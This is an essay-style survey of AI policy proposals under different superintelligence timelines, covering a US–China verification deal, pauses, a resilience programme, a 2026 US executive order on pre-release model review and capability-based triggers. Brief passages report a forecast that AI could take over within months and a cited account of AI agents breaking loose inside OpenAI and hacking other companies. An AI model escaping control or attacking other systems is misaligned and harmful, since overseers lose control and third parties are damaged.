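In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the common complaint that tracking chips would create a surveillance state. He retells a story about a Washington insider who kept proposing ordinary regulation to people in Silicon Valley and was told each time that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship.

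The more serious objection is that the United States and China want conflicting terms, which better inspection can't resolve. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still have to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment.

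*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing but lacks procedures for deciding what to allow. A reader of the announcement adds that the plan seems to assume American leaders will accept its whole view of AI by 2028.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt that the deal will happen, but they don't show that it would be a bad one. The expected date also affects the bargaining. A government that thinks superintelligence is three years away might give up its lead to avoid a disaster, while one that thinks it is 25 years away would gain almost nothing by doing so. For the deal to happen, both governments would have to believe in an early date at about the same time.

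### The resilience programme

On the day the AI Futures Project called for a pause, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold the view of *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of its effects will depend on organisations, which change slowly.

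Kapoor and colleagues object to two common attitudes. Many AI company leaders assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform those institutions. For example, they would look for ways to speed up drug testing if AI finds promising drugs faster than doctors can test them, perhaps by using more computer simulation.

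They also want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected defence. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't think it is enough to align each model or keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. Power grids and other essential services are an obvious place to start. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators are adopting AI in such systems faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company would benefit from being able to run its network when the AI fails, whichever decade that happens in.

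Curriculum reform is among the slowest measures. A child who starts school in 2026 will finish around 2039, so a new curriculum will not affect most of the workforce until the 2040s or later. That timing suits a 25-year forecast well. The reform would be too late if the singularity came in two years, and schools would have to change their lessons several more times if it took a century.

Social insurance is somewhat quicker, but Sarma and colleagues warn against waiting for mass unemployment before starting. Larger unemployment payments, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and set up. Governments can provide cruder help faster in an emergency, as the United States did when it began sending cash to most households within weeks of passing its Covid-19 relief law in March 2020. If AI came in two years, displaced workers could probably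 expect one-off payments of that kind, but little to replace their jobs.

The resilience programme's greatest weakness is that it may not have enough time. Its supporters have to answer the view, set out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), that an intelligence explosion will come within a few years and transform the world shortly afterwards. Häggström reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could plausibly take over within six to twelve months. No legislature could reform its institutions that fast, and a superintelligence might get past defences built against weaker systems.

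Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI can't yet do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat such tests often to get early warning of self-improving AI. The rejections are a good reason to doubt the six-month forecast, but if a later test gave a different result, faster measures would still be needed alongside resilience.

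### Plans for 2027 and for later

All of these proposals are subject to Mowshowitz's test that a plan must work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year a little below 50%, so a government that prepared for only one outcome would take a very large risk.

On its own, Plan A fails his test because it needs one or two years to develop the means of verification. Pausing first would fix that, but a pause with no plan for ending it fails if AI turns out to be far away, since voters and companies are unlikely to accept it for decades. The resilience programme is well suited to a long wait but badly suited to AI arriving in 2027. Governments can combine all three, and they can start on the cheap parts before agreeing on the rest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes measures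 to speed up verification technology, improve resilience and give governments a better view of automated AI research.

A pause could also have an expiry date. In 2025 the LessWrong user Valentine, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, asked people worried about AI to reconsider if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". A law that lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it would force legislators to reconsider in the same way. People with long forecasts would also find it easier to accept. The drawback is that the vote might come when AI was dangerous but seemed harmless.

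### The US framework for early access to models

The United States has already made policy as quickly as short forecasts require. Anthropic's Mythos model, launched in April 2026, worried officials in Washington and Brussels. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that established voluntary government reviews of the most powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the order closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump's administration revoked in January 2025.

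The order gave officials 60 days to design the system. As Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

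It is doubtful whether this is really voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The government still had not published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

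Critics disagree about whether the order gives the government too much power or too little. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids the usual process for making rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, likes the structure but wants it to be mandatory. Both problems result partly from acting quickly. A president can issue an order without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily.

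That is a reasonable trade if AI comes in two years. If it comes in 25, the United States will need a law that outlasts several presidents. Passing a law takes much longer than issuing an order. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between. If AI takes a century, the 2026 order will matter mainly as a precedent.

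The order also seems poorly designed for an intelligence explosion. The 30 days count back from a model's release, so they might never begin for a company that kept a model for its own research. A test of hacking ability could also miss a system that was very good at AI research but not at hacking.

### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

A threshold like the National Security Agency's lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on a date, because they decide now what to do once AI can do a particular thing. Someone who expects that to take a hundred years can easily accept the commitment, because it will require little of them until then.

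Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI has been shown to do, even before anyone sells it, and say help for workers can be based on actual changes in jobs and wages. They suggest that governments reconsider long forecasts if AI completes multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon, since by METR's measure the best models already complete week-long tasks about half the time.

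But they are wary of tripwires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to define in advance, and when AI seems to reach it, people argue about whether it has.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government decides to act when AI can do a month-long task, and AI becomes dangerous when it can do a year-long one, about 3.6 doublings in task length later. Suppose also that the government learns of the first event two months late and takes twelve months to respond.

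| Pace of progress | Time from trigger to danger | Time left after discovery and response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days (historical) | 25 months | 11 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months (current) | 13 months | 1 month too late |
| 3.6 months at first, then each doubling 20% shorter | 10 months | 4 months too late |

The same trigger would have worked at the historical pace but fails at the current one. The government could set the trigger at a week-long task instead, which would add about two doublings but make the government more likely to act on a false alarm. It could also prepare its response in advance and cut the twelve months to a few weeks.

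Outsiders could realistically find out two months late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders didn't learn until August that things were much worse. A company that hid a breakthrough on purpose could probably keep it secret for longer. Capability triggers therefore need inspectors, or at least a legal duty to report what unreleased models can do.

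### How policy moves the date

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 describe what companies could do if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They don't predict what governments will allow.

Suppose the chance of such a researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and the chance that governments or companies stop the work in time is 25%. If the two are unrelated, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. But governments are more likely to act when AI looks close. If the work were stopped only in cases where the researcher would otherwise have arrived, the overall chance would fall to 35%. The possibility of a slowdown also makes the forecast harder to score, because a forecaster could be right about the technology even if no such researcher arrives in 2027.

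A pause may also delay AI by less than its own length. Take the rates from the forecasts based on computing power, in which training computation grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms improve threefold. A five-year cap on the size of training runs would stop most of the growth in computation, but chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still improve the algorithms. By the end, companies would have gained about three orders of magnitude, which would otherwise have taken 2.7 years. The five-year pause would therefore delay AI by only about 2.3 years. If it also stopped research on algorithms, the delay would be about 4.4 years, which helps to explain why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training. (Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large runs to test them on, but companies might stockpile chips.)

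Forecasts can also bring the date forward. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, citing Moore's law as an example. It began as an observation about computer chips and became a target, because manufacturers knew they would fall behind if they missed it. A government that believes its rival will have superintelligence in 2027 may race to build its own, so a warning meant to bring about a pause could instead speed up development.

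Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their dates would change under different policies. Plan A gives two such dates, 2030 without a deal and 2040 with one. Surveys that ask only when AI will arrive leave each respondent to guess what governments will do, so two people who give the same year may be assuming opposite policies.
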